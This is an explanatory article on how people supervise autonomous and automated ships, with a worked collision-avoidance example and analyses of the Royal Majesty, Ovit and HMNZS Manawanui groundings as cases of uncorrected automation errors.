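# Human Oversight of Autonomous Ships and What Happens When AI Errors Go Uncorrected

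## How a ship steers itself and what its supervisor does

An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, and the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a first, voluntary code for such ships in 2026. They include a 24-metre survey craft with nobody on board, which people run from an office ashore, and an 80-metre container ship that leaves the quay and docks by itself while a navigator stands on its bridge. Owners want such ships partly because crews are expensive and scarce. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026), an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026.

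Safety is the other common argument. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of 100 studies, cites an estimate that human error causes 89 to 96 percent of collisions. That figure needs some care, because collision statistics include the errors that ended in a collision but leave out the times a watchkeeper noticed a bad radar plot and corrected it. Automation may prevent some human errors, but it may also remove the person who corrected others.

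Almost every design keeps a supervisor, a person responsible for watching the automation and correcting it. Some supervisors work on the ship's bridge. Others, called remote operators, work in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which they can operate some or all of its functions. Lützhöft and Porathe (2024), in a chapter of *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, point out that maritime rules, and the ship designs that follow from them, have always treated people as the backup when advanced systems fail. On a conventional ship, a crew that loses its electronics can fall back on mechanical controls, and in the end on handwheels that open and close the valves. A remote operator can't reach these controls and depends entirely on the data link to the ship.

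### From the sensors to the rudder

Lützhöft and Porathe describe a bridge watch as two tasks, avoiding collisions and monitoring the voyage so that the ship does not run aground. Software can take over much of both, but a supervisor has far more time to catch a mistake in the route than one in collision avoidance. A planner draws the route before departure, so if one leg crosses a shoal, a second person or program has hours to find the mistake by comparing each leg with the charted depths. Collision avoidance begins when another ship comes within range and ends some minutes later. The two tasks can also conflict, because turning away from a ship can mean turning towards shallow water. A supervisor judging an avoiding manoeuvre therefore needs the chart as well as the traffic picture.

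A collision avoidance system is software that predicts the movements of nearby ships and proposes or carries out a change of course or speed. It sits in the middle of a chain that starts with the sensors. Radar measures the distance and direction of objects that reflect its pulses. The automatic identification system, AIS, is a radio broadcast in which each ship reports its identity, position, course and speed. Cameras show shapes and lights, and satellite positioning gives the ship's own position. Designers combine these sensors because each has weaknesses. Waves and rain clutter a radar picture, fog obscures a camera's view, and many small boats carry no AIS. If another ship's satellite receiver is half a mile out, the position it broadcasts over AIS is wrong by the same amount. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of sensor combinations,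 describes field trials by Han and colleagues in 2023 in which a vessel ran without a crew through complex coastal traffic, so the whole chain can work outside a laboratory.

The next step is detection and tracking. The software has to decide which radar echo, AIS report and shape in the camera image belong to the same ship, and then join successive observations into a track. *NavEYE* (2026), which presents one such system, describes two difficulties. First, radar and AIS errors change with distance, and the track can jump when one of the two drops out and comes back. Second, a camera image shows a ship's direction but doesn't directly give its position on the chart, so when several ships are close together the software can attach the image of one to the track of another. NavEYE addresses this by requiring both direction and distance to match. The tests used recorded sensor data and measured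 how accurate and continuous the tracks were, but not whether a person looking at the screen would notice a swapped track.

The software uses the tracks to predict where each ship will be. The simplest method assumes each ship will keep its present course and speed. This prediction is wrong when the other ship turns, for instance to follow a bend in the channel or to pick up a pilot, and nothing on the screen reveals the error until the turn shows in the track.

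The system then looks for a manoeuvre that keeps clear of other ships and obeys the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The main rules for two power-driven ships in sight of each other cover three cases. If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). If one is overtaking the other, it keeps out of the way. If their courses cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, where it can, avoids crossing ahead. The other ship "stands on", holding its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. It may take avoiding action once the give-way ship is plainly not doing so, and it must when the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision. Avoiding action has to be early, and large enough for the other ship to notice. Further rules cover fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ships that cannot manoeuvre. In fog,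 when ships cannot see each other, no ship has the right to stand on.

Software can break these rules even when its sensors work correctly. A ship that approaches from well behind the beam is overtaking, while one that approaches from a little further forward is crossing, and the two cases can put the duty to give way on different ships. A small error in the angle can therefore make the system hold its course when it should turn. Other parts of the rules are hard to code because they give no number. They require action in "ample time", for example, but a program needs a figure in minutes or miles.

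In the last step, steering, the control software converts the chosen manoeuvre into rudder and engine commands and compares the result with the plan. The ship can depart from the plan even when the calculation is right, because a deeply loaded hull in a strong wind turns more slowly than it does in the model used to make the plan.

### Closest point of approach

An error early in this chain travels to the end of it, and the supervisor often sees only the end, in the form of two numbers. The closest point of approach, or CPA, is the smallest distance that will separate two ships if both keep their course and speed. TCPA is the time left until they reach it. Let **r** be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and **v** the other ship's velocity minus one's own. After a time t the other ship lies at **r** + **v**t. Setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives the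 moment at which that distance is smallest:

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

While the ships are closing, **r**·**v** is negative and TCPA is positive. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose own ship, as sailors call the ship they are on, is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 miles north of it, is heading west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the relative position **r** is (4, 4) and the relative velocity **v** is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). Then **r**·**v** is −96 and |**v**|² is 288, so TCPA is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The relative position is then (0, 0), so CPA is zero and the ships would collide. The other ship is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way.

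Suppose the tracker places the other ship half a mile too far north. The software works with **r** = (4, 4.5) and gets a TCPA of a little over 21 minutes, with a relative position then of (−0.25, 0.25). The display shows the other ship crossing ahead and clearing own ship by about 0.35 miles, some 650 metres. Every step of the calculation after the wrong position is correct. A careful navigator would probably want more room, but this looks like an uncomfortable encounter rather than a collision. The alarm sounds if someone has set the limit at half a mile, but not if it is set at a quarter of a mile. Even a small error can produce this kind of result. If the position were right but the other ship's speed were taken as 11 knots instead of 12, the display would show a pass at about a quarter of a mile.

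A supervisor could have used an old sailors' test that is included in the COLREGs. If another ship comes nearer and its compass bearing hardly changes, there is a risk of collision. The table follows the example to its end, with the half-mile error held constant. The last column gives the true miss distance if own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at that moment and keeps its speed. For simplicity, the turn is assumed to be instant.

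| Minutes to collision | True distance (miles) | Bearing by eye or camera | Bearing of the tracked position | CPA on the display (miles) | Miss distance after the turn (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.7 | 45° | 42° | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 45° | 39° | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 45° | 34° | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 45° | 24° | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The displayed CPA never changes, so watching it more carefully would not help. A supervisor could notice the error by comparing the steady 45-degree bearing seen out of the window with the drifting bearing of the tracked position. At 20 minutes the two differ by about three degrees, which few people would notice, and a turn would still leave a mile and a half. At five minutes the difference is eleven degrees and easier to see, but the same turn leaves less than half a mile. A supervisor whose screen shows only the fused track, without a camera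 picture, cannot detect the error at any distance.

### Three places for the supervisor

Designers can give the supervisor three different places in this process, and the same error has a different chance of discovery in each.

The supervisor may have to approve each manoeuvre. The software proposes a turn, and the ship makes it only if somebody accepts. Somebody therefore at least glances at every proposal, but approval only covers what the software proposes. If the tracker misses a fishing boat, or shows a comfortable pass when a collision is coming, the software proposes nothing and the supervisor has nothing to reject. Withholding approval until everything is clear is also unsafe, because the ship meanwhile stays on its old course, which in the worked example leads to the collision.

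Under a second arrangement, the ship acts on its own while the supervisor watches and may step in. This removes the delay of asking first, but if the supervisor is slow to react, a bad manoeuvre goes ahead as readily as a good one. The supervisor has to find the fault without a prompt and be sure enough of it to interrupt a machine that is usually right.

The person may also do something else until an alert sounds. Zhang and colleagues describe these last two roles among remote operators: a backup operator who evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take control, and a standby operator who waits until the system issues an explicit request. Standby saves the most labour but also depends most on the software, since the alert comes from the same chain that may contain the error. In the example, with the alarm limit at a quarter of a mile, the standby operator would have received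 no alert.

The same review lists five ways in which a hazard can play out. The system may detect the hazard and propose a solution that the operator approves, or one that the operator rejects in favour of steering by hand. The system may detect the hazard but have no solution to propose. The operator alone may detect it, or both may miss it. When people call human oversight a safeguard, they usually have in mind the fourth case, in which the operator detects a hazard that the system missed. This requires an operator who is already looking. Approval doesn't guarantee safety either, since the operator may approve a bad proposal.

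### What it takes to correct an error

To correct the automation, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act while there is still room. If any of these steps fails, the error goes uncorrected. In the example, noticing means seeing that the camera and the track give different bearings. Understanding means working out which to believe, and recognizing that the apparent close pass is a collision course. Deciding means choosing a turn that also suits the depth of water and the other traffic. Acting means overriding the system by taking control of the function it is running, then waiting for the hull to respond.

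The takeover itself can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues collect studies that search systematically for unsafe human actions by asking what would happen if the operator gave each command needlessly, too early, too late or not at all. A remote operator may take control unnecessarily or fail to take it. Once in control, the operator may set the wrong rudder angle or misunderstand who in the team is steering. These studies use models of the task to identify possible mistakes, and do not count how often operators made them.

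*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a survey by Wróbel and colleagues about conventional merchant ships. The survey suggests that a person who has been doing something else needs minutes to walk to the controls, grasp the situation and respond. The time available in a hazardous situation is also several minutes, and both figures vary a good deal. These are survey estimates, but if they are roughly right, there is little time to spare. In the worked example, a supervisor who gets the alert ten minutes before the collision and needs five to grasp it has only five left to act. The turn that would have cleared the other ship by 0.7 miles now clears it by 0.4.

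That supervisor has to regain situation awareness, which is usually defined as having three parts: perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A navigator can have the first without the others. Seeing a ship on the starboard bow is perception, recognising that the navigator's own ship must give way is understanding, and expecting a collision in 20 minutes is foresight. The steps of correction depend on all three but are distinct from them, so finding good situation awareness in a study does not show that people catch errors. However, someone who has lost track of the traffic is unlikely to spot a fault in how the machine represents it.

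Working from shore makes this harder in some respects. Zhang and colleagues write that a remote operator loses what mariners call "ship sense", which includes feeling the hull move and having a full view outside. Video arrives late and is sometimes degraded. They describe a comparison in a bridge simulator at UiT, a Norwegian university, in which an operator met the same traffic once with only radar data and once with a camera of limited field of view added. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said afterwards that a full bridge view would have allowed an earlier judgement. The comparison involved only one operator, and the radar data contained no planted error to find, but it does show that the choice of manoeuvre can depend on what the screen includes.

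Even when the information is available, a supervisor can miss an error through automation bias or loss of vigilance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. A supervisor who approves proposals might accept a turn that a glance at the chart would have ruled out, while a standby operator might assume that no alert means no danger. Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during long monitoring of something that rarely goes wrong. Better information may not be enough to correct automation bias, because the supervisor may be looking straight at the evidence and still believe the machine. An alert might help a supervisor whose attention has lapsed, provided that the system detects the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention that prolonged monitoring can cause boredom and that passive monitoring can leave operators "out of the loop"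 when an emergency arrives. Improving the automation makes its errors rarer, which makes it harder for supervisors to stay alert for them.

Too little trust also does damage. Some of the studies in the review use signal detection theory, which sorts decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A supervisor who overrides every manoeuvre will miss no errors but will also reject every good manoeuvre, each time replacing a sound plan with steering by hand at short notice. A fair test of supervision therefore has to count needless interventions as well as errors caught, and few tests do this. According to the review, most of the studies that measured trust used rating-scale questionnaires, which record how operators felt about the system rather than how often they caught its mistakes.

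### Supervision in 2026

The best-known autonomous ship, the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, still had a crew aboard in mid-2026. It carries fertiliser products about seven miles along the Norwegian coast for its owner, Yara. Yara's *Yara Birkeland, two years on* (2024) described a ship that could leave the quay, sail to the next port and dock by itself while "the navigator onboard is overlooking the voyage". This is the second arrangement, with the supervisor on the bridge. Yara still planned to test the AI system that would perceive the ship's surroundings and choose its course. It then expected the trial period, originally due to end in 2024, to be nearly complete by early 2026.

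Since then, the engineer has moved ashore. Kongsberg Maritime, which makes the control systems, obtained approval in principle for one chief engineer to monitor the power, ballast and deck machinery of three ships from a remote operations centre. The ships are *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges, *Marit* and *Therese*, that belong to the grocery company ASKO. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* (2026) reports that each shore operator supervised one ship from July 2025 and two from October, and that a trial with three began in February 2026, with bridge teams still aboard all of them. In June SINTEF described moving the navigator ashore, and then the captain, as goals that still needed approval. *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, had two people on board who could take control. Headlines about one person supervising three ships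 therefore refer to monitoring machinery, not navigation. Noticing a ballast fault makes very different demands on a supervisor than noticing that a ship is on a collision course.

Smaller vessels have gone further. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre survey craft, began work in 2025 with a support vessel nearby to provide "human eyes", an executive of its operator, Reach Subsea, told Marine Technology News. Later that year the Norwegian authorities let it sail alone, after what Kongsberg Maritime calls extensive reporting and risk assessments. Kongsberg also says that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas occasionally interrupted the connection, and a remote operator who loses the connection loses both the picture and the controls. In May 2026 Britain accepted the Norwegian certificate for work in its waters. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore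 energy operations* (2026) calls the craft "fully autonomous", while its maker calls it remotely operated, so it is more useful to ask who is watching the vessel and when than to rely on these labels.

Operators answer that question differently. OMS Group, which opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 for its uncrewed survey vessels, employs certified master mariners as pilots and promises continuous watchkeeping, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). At Ocean Infinity, a small team ashore oversees several surveillance vessels at once and intervenes when required. Haagensen (2026), one of the company's presidents, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that recovery procedures have to exist in advance because nobody can go and fix things by hand. The European project SEAMLESS, whose participants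 include SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime, comes closest to supervision by alert. In normal running, its screens show the shore crew only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship gets into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens change to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over some of them. These descriptions come from the companies and the project themselves and don't include measurements of how well the arrangements work.

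Commercial interest and doubts about supervision both centre on how many ships one person can oversee. In their review, Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept" for quiet open sea, in which one operator spends about ten minutes on each of six vessels, so every ship is inspected once an hour and goes unwatched for the other 50 minutes. The collision in the worked example took 20 minutes and could begin and end between two inspections, so safety under this scheme depends on the alert. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that current interfaces support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed vessel. In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* stated that there was no known published demonstration of one operator supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. SEAMLESS has since managed several ships as one fleet in the Oslofjord, in late May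 2026, and SINTEF presents the exercise as proof that this is feasible. SINTEF's account gives no figures for how many errors arose or how many of them the operators caught.

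## Accidents in which people did not correct the ship's automation

Accident investigators can use voyage recorders, equipment logs and interviews to establish what the people on a bridge could have seen and how long they had to act, sometimes to the second. Investigators study one event at a time and do not measure how often people in that position fail. Three groundings, of a cruise ship in 1995, a chemical tanker in 2013 and a navy ship in 2024, show in detail how people can fail to correct a ship's automation.

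None of the three ships was autonomous. The automation consisted of autopilots, satellite receivers and electronic charts that follow fixed rules and contain no AI. But because equipment held the ship on a course or guided it along a route, the officer of the watch, who is in charge of the ship during a shift on the bridge, was supervising automation. All three ships had good visibility and working propulsion and steering. The time available to correct the error ranged from about three minutes to more than two days.

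### Royal Majesty, 1995: a false position

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

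The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna ran across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the connection at the antenna began to fail. The satellite signal came back briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's present position from its last known position, heading and speed, but doesn't account for the sideways push of wind and current.

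The autopilot was following a programmed track and needed true positions to correct for that push. Each message from the receiver included the device type and a flag that marked the position as valid or invalid. After the cable failed, the device type still read "GP", for GPS, but the flag changed to invalid. The programmers had not made the autopilot read the flag. They expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blank positions or repeat the same one, but this receiver sent plausible estimates that moved along the track. The industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning, so the two manufacturers, Raytheon and STN Atlas, made different assumptions. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should still have programmed the autopilot to read the flag.

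A second safeguard also failed. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm whenever the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This check compared two independent sources only while the receiver had a satellite signal. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log. They would therefore almost match however far the ship drifted, and the alarm did not sound.

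A wind from the east-northeast was pushing the ship west-southwest. The NTSB estimated that a wind of that strength could produce a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry a ship about eight miles in a day, and the wind also pushed against the ship's tall superstructure. The 17-mile error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour. Over more than 500 miles of open sea, this put the ship's track off by less than two degrees, too little for anyone on the bridge to feel. The report says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, which is the length of the whole voyage, but the time from the final loss of the signal to the grounding was a little over 33 hours.

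#### What the officers could have noticed

The receiver gave a warning chirp that lasted one second and was about as loud as a wristwatch's. From then on, its small screen showed the abbreviations SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The receiver stood in the chart room behind the main console, and although it had a switch for an external alarm, the installer had not connected one. Three officers took turns plotting the ship's position every hour from the coordinates on this screen. They read it roughly thirty times, each time within inches of the two abbreviations. All three knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them.

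Past experience may explain this. The crew had often met brief losses of the GPS signal, which made the map on the radar screen jump about. The same abbreviations appeared then, but the autopilot's loud alarm usually went off too. The officers had learned to wait for that alarm, which could not work on this voyage. The NTSB calls this reliance a primary/backup inversion, a term from Wiener and Curry's 1980 study of flight decks. In such an inversion, people come to rely on the backup warning and stop looking at the indicator it backs up.

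The officers' hourly plotting could not reveal the error, because they marked GPS positions on a paper chart and compared them with an electronic map that used the same GPS positions. They could have checked these against a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations ashore. After the grounding, that receiver showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship must by then have been well over ten miles off its track, and the NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C receiver had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The company's instructions did not require officers to compare the receivers or write down the readings, so the only evidence of any comparison is what the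 officers remembered.

As the ship neared land, the evidence became visible from the bridge. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo to port, roughly when and where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marks a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. When the captain telephoned to ask about the entrance buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He told neither the captain nor the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, that he had not seen it.

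The second officer reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to six, which left Nantucket off the screen. Around 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which are about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from there. The officer acknowledged each report but did nothing. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 16 miles west of the lanes. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the officer did not respond, because the call conveyed no urgency and came in the middle of a conversation in Portuguese.

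The officer on watch never found the second buoy in the traffic lanes. The master asked about it at 21:45 and again at about 22:00, and both times the officer claimed to have seen it. He later told investigators that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. A few minutes after the master's second question, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and the ship sailed through it. At about 22:20 the ship swerved sharply, and the officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, set the other radar to the 12-mile range, saw Nantucket less than ten miles away and ordered the rudder hard to starboard. The ship ran aground before the helmsman could carry out the order.

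Officers normally set the depth sounder's alarm to go off with three metres of water under the keel. Somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbour, where it would otherwise sound all the time. The NTSB estimates that the usual setting might have given the second officer a warning as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

#### Which steps failed

To correct the automation, officers must notice an error, understand it, decide what to do and act. For most of the voyage, the officers failed to notice the error. In the last two hours, the lookouts noticed the lights and the discoloured water and reported them to the second officer, but he failed to understand what they meant. He trusted the map on the screen and found reasons to set each report aside. He was plotting positions and answering his lookouts throughout, so this was automation bias rather than a loss of vigilance. In the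 NTSB's words, the officers were "sailing the map display". By the time anyone decided to turn, the ship no longer had room to do so.

A clearer alarm would very probably have prevented the accident. If the receiver's alarm had sounded until somebody silenced it, the officers would have learned of the antenna fault within about an hour of leaving port. An independent position check at almost any point in the second day would also have worked, and software could have compared the positions without relying on anyone's attention. The NTSB recommended both the clearer alarm and the independent check.

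The case for adding a second person is weaker, because the Royal Majesty already had several. Two lookouts were on duty, and the master repeatedly telephoned or visited the bridge. But the master looked at the same map and plotted positions as his officers, and when he asked for other evidence, the second officer gave him a false answer. The lookouts had independent evidence but reported it only to the second officer, who discounted it.

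STN Atlas had warned in its manual that with a faultless system "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The Royal Majesty already had some automatic supervision, the 200-metre alarm, and the officers stopped checking for themselves partly because they trusted it.

### Ovit, 2013: an unsafe route

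The tanker Ovit had an accurate position but a faulty route when it ran onto the Varne Bank, a marked shoal in the Dover Strait, at 04:34 on 18 September 2013. It was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. The ship floated off on the rising tide less than three hours later, with little damage beyond lost paint. *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), found that the ship stopped about 200 metres from its planned track, which went straight over the bank.

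The Ovit carried no paper charts. Its officers navigated with an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship and its planned route on a digital chart and raises alarms. The third officer, on his first contract since qualifying, had drawn the route on 15 September. He checked it for dangers by scrolling along each leg and zooming in, and he ticked "no" beside the question about routing hazards on the planning checklist. The second officer, who was officially the ship's navigator, did not supervise him. The master did not check the route before departure, and the chief officer did not look at the route ahead when he took over the watch at 02:30.

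The chart system had a better check, a function that compares the track with the charted dangers and opens by default when somebody activates a new route. The people on board the Ovit had not noticed that their route was unsafe, but when MAIB inspectors opened the route check with that route selected, they found a long list of hazards, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank.

The inspectors then showed the page to the ship's deck officers, who pointed to the words "no alarms" in the lower half of the screen and took them to mean that the route was clear. The words referred to the system's input data, and the warning about the route was at the top of the same page. The test was informal and involved only a handful of people and one screen, but the officers misread the page even after the accident. If the third officer had used the route check, he might well have thought the route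 was clear.

#### Alarms that meant nothing

The system should also have warned the crew as the ship approached the bank. An ECDIS has to sound an alarm when the ship is about to cross the safety contour, a depth line that the officers choose to separate safe water from unsafe. The company's formula added the ship's draught of 7.9 metres to the metre or so by which a moving hull sinks, and multiplied the sum by 1.5:

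(7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres

The chart had no line at that depth, so the system would have used the next deeper one, at 20 metres. But the setting was still the manufacturer's default of 30 metres. The Ovit had already crossed that line safely at 02:51, and MAIB thinks crossings were so routine that the officers probably ignored them. A menu option set to "never" had almost certainly disabled this alarm anyway.

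Other alarms had also failed. The limit for straying from the planned route was set to zero, so the system kept logging off-track alarms that carried no information. The loudspeaker was silent because it was wrongly configured, perhaps since installation. The officers knew it was silent and had not reported it. The chief officer was also using a general chart at a scale of 1:350,000, although a coastal chart at 1:45,000 was available on board. A pattern of bars across the screen warned that detail might be missing, but he did not know what it meant. In a later simulator reconstruction, a shallow-water alert appeared at 04:27, seven minutes before the grounding. On the Ovit, such an alert could appear only as text on the display.

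The deck cadet on lookout, one of two people outside this chain who also had a chance to intervene, saw flashing white lights ahead and did not report them. The reconstruction showed that the buoys on either side of the bank would have come into view about 25 minutes before the grounding, which MAIB considers ample time to find the mistake and turn.

At Dover Coastguard, an alarm sounded at 04:11 because the tanker was heading for the bank. The trainee on duty was busy on the radio with another vessel and chose "authorise", the option for ships that can safely cross, which silenced the alarm permanently. If the trainee had chosen "acknowledge", the alarm would have sounded again when the tanker entered the danger zone. The watch manager and the watch officer were both away on a meal break.

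The chief officer did not realise at first that the ship had run aground. When an engineering alarm sounded three minutes after the grounding, he thought the machinery had broken down. When the coastguard asked how much water was under the keel, he answered about ten metres. He realised that the ship was aground only when he zoomed in on the chart at about 04:53, 19 minutes after the grounding.

The crew did not notice the problem when planning the route or later on watch. A clearer display would have helped, especially a route-check page without the misleading "no alarms" and a chart at the right scale. An independent position check would not have helped, because the ship was almost exactly where its officers thought it was. An independent depth reading might have helped, but nobody had set an alarm on the echo sounder.

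A second person could have caught the error by looking at the route. The company's procedures already required this as well as the software check, so another check would have helped only if someone had carried it out. An industry inspector had visited the Ovit ten days earlier, when a different officer was doing the planning. He or she described the passage plan as well prepared and did not notice that the alarm was silent.

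### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024: an autopilot nobody knew was on

Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty and the Ovit, those on the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui could see the danger and tried hard to avoid it. On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying uncharted water beside a reef off Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. It was sailing back and forth along survey lines and had to turn before reaching the reef. At about 18:15, the ship was half a mile from the reef and heading towards it at around six knots when the officer of the watch tried to turn to starboard. The ship did not respond because the autopilot was still holding it on a heading of 340 degrees.

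The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, whose final report appeared in April 2025, reconstructed the next minutes from the voyage data recorder. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel. To go astern, the officer had to turn them around as well as apply power.

| Time | Before the first impact | On the bridge | Response of the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | 4 min 51 s | Autopilot comes on | Steady on 340° |
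| 18:14:47 | 3 min 12 s | Officer moves the controls to turn to starboard | Thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | 2 min 39 s | Chart system alarm sounds, nobody comments | Steady on 340° |
| 18:15:57 | 2 min 2 s | Officer reports no steering to starboard | Steady on 340° |
| 18:16:43 | 1 min 16 s | Officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power | Thrusters do not swivel as ordered |
| 18:17:00 | 59 s | Officer applies full power | Thrusters still push ahead |
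| 18:17:20 | 39 s | Commanding officer reaches the bridge | Steady on 340° |
| 18:17:59 | 0 | Grinding noises | Hits the reef at 10.7 knots |

The recording suggests that the power setting reached the thrusters while the autopilot kept control of their direction. The order for full power astern therefore drove the ship forward faster. It struck the reef several times and became stuck about 90 seconds after the first impact. At 18:27:34 somebody asked about taking the ship "out of auto". The crew switched the autopilot off a few seconds later and the thrusters began to respond, but this was almost ten minutes too late. The crew could not get the ship off the reef. Everyone evacuated safely, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

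The crew first remarked on the problem a little over a minute after the first failed turn, but they misunderstood its cause. According to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*, a summary of the inquiry's interim report stated that the crew believed something else had gone wrong and did not check that the ship was under manual control. They quickly decided what to do and acted based on the wrong diagnosis, which made the accident worse.

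The New Zealand Defence Force points out that the correct first response to a thruster failure is to take the ship out of autopilot. An officer who believed that the thrusters had failed and followed that drill would therefore have removed the real fault despite the wrong diagnosis. The ship had planned to practise its engineering emergency drills that morning but did not hold them because it was too close to the reef.

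It is not clear that more people would have helped here either. Six were on the bridge in the minutes before the grounding, including one assigned to oversee the officer of the watch during the survey, and others came up when they heard the call for the commanding officer. The inquiry found that the overseer did not understand the ship's systems well enough for the task and had not completed all the thruster courses. Neither the overseer nor the commanding officer held the ship-specific endorsement that the navy's rules required. These gaps explain only part of the failure, because the officer of the watch and an officer who arrived with the commanding officer both held the endorsement, yet everyone was working on the same wrong problem. A second person might have helped if they had one fixed task, such as reading out the steering mode whenever the ship did not respond to the controls.

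An independent position check would not have helped, because the crew could already see the land. A clearer display is the most promising of the three remedies, but it would have to show that the autopilot was on, preferably with an alert that sounded as soon as somebody moved the manual controls. The recorder stored both the ordered and the actual thruster angles, so a computer could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. But a mismatch alone looks the same as a broken thruster, so flagging it would have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief.

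### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

These cases are not enough to judge how bad people are at correcting automation. That requires a failure rate, which is the number of errors that supervisors failed to correct in time divided by the number that needed correcting. Accident reports cover some of the errors that went uncorrected and almost none of those that crews corrected. Suppose that ten ships run aground in a year because nobody corrected an error. The ten accident reports would be the same whether crews corrected 90 other errors that year, for a failure rate of 10 percent, or 99,990, for a failure rate of 0.01 percent.

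Successful corrections leave few records, and the three investigations found some only incidentally. The Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with losses of the GPS signal many times. They had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to a mode that simply held a course before silencing the alarm, because otherwise the autopilot accepted the bad positions. The losses generally lasted a few minutes. Nobody seems to have counted them, and they appear in the NTSB report only because investigators were asking why the officers had missed the last one.

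The Manawanui's recorder shows a similar pattern. In the 15 minutes before the grounding, the ship made at least two turns under manual control, at 18:04 and 18:11, and went back to autopilot after each. The crew therefore got the steering mode right twice and wrong once in that time. These figures can't be used as a failure rate, because the survey had been going on for about 20 hours and had presumably involved many such turns, and the inquiry had no reason to count the ones that went well.

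The count of uncorrected errors is incomplete too, because many of them do no harm. If the wind had blown from the opposite side, the Royal Majesty would have drifted away from Nantucket, and its officers might have found the loose cable in Boston without any investigator hearing of it. The Ovit had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the three months before it grounded. Its officers had worked with the silent alarm for a considerable time, according to MAIB, but it had not led to an accident until that September.

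This selection also distorts comparisons between safeguards. An accident happens only when every safeguard has failed, so in accident reports every safeguard looks useless. The master's visits to the bridge did not prevent the Royal Majesty accident, but the report on it cannot show how often such visits have prevented others. Likewise, the remedies considered for each of these cases are judgements about what would have changed the outcome of that case, and they do not show which remedy prevents the most accidents.

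Even a complete count would have to separate different kinds of error. The Royal Majesty's officers coped with a loss of signal when it set off a loud alarm, but failed when it did not. A single average would hide this difference. It would also be weak evidence about an autonomous ship, whose software may fail in ways that officers have never met and whose supervisor may be ashore.

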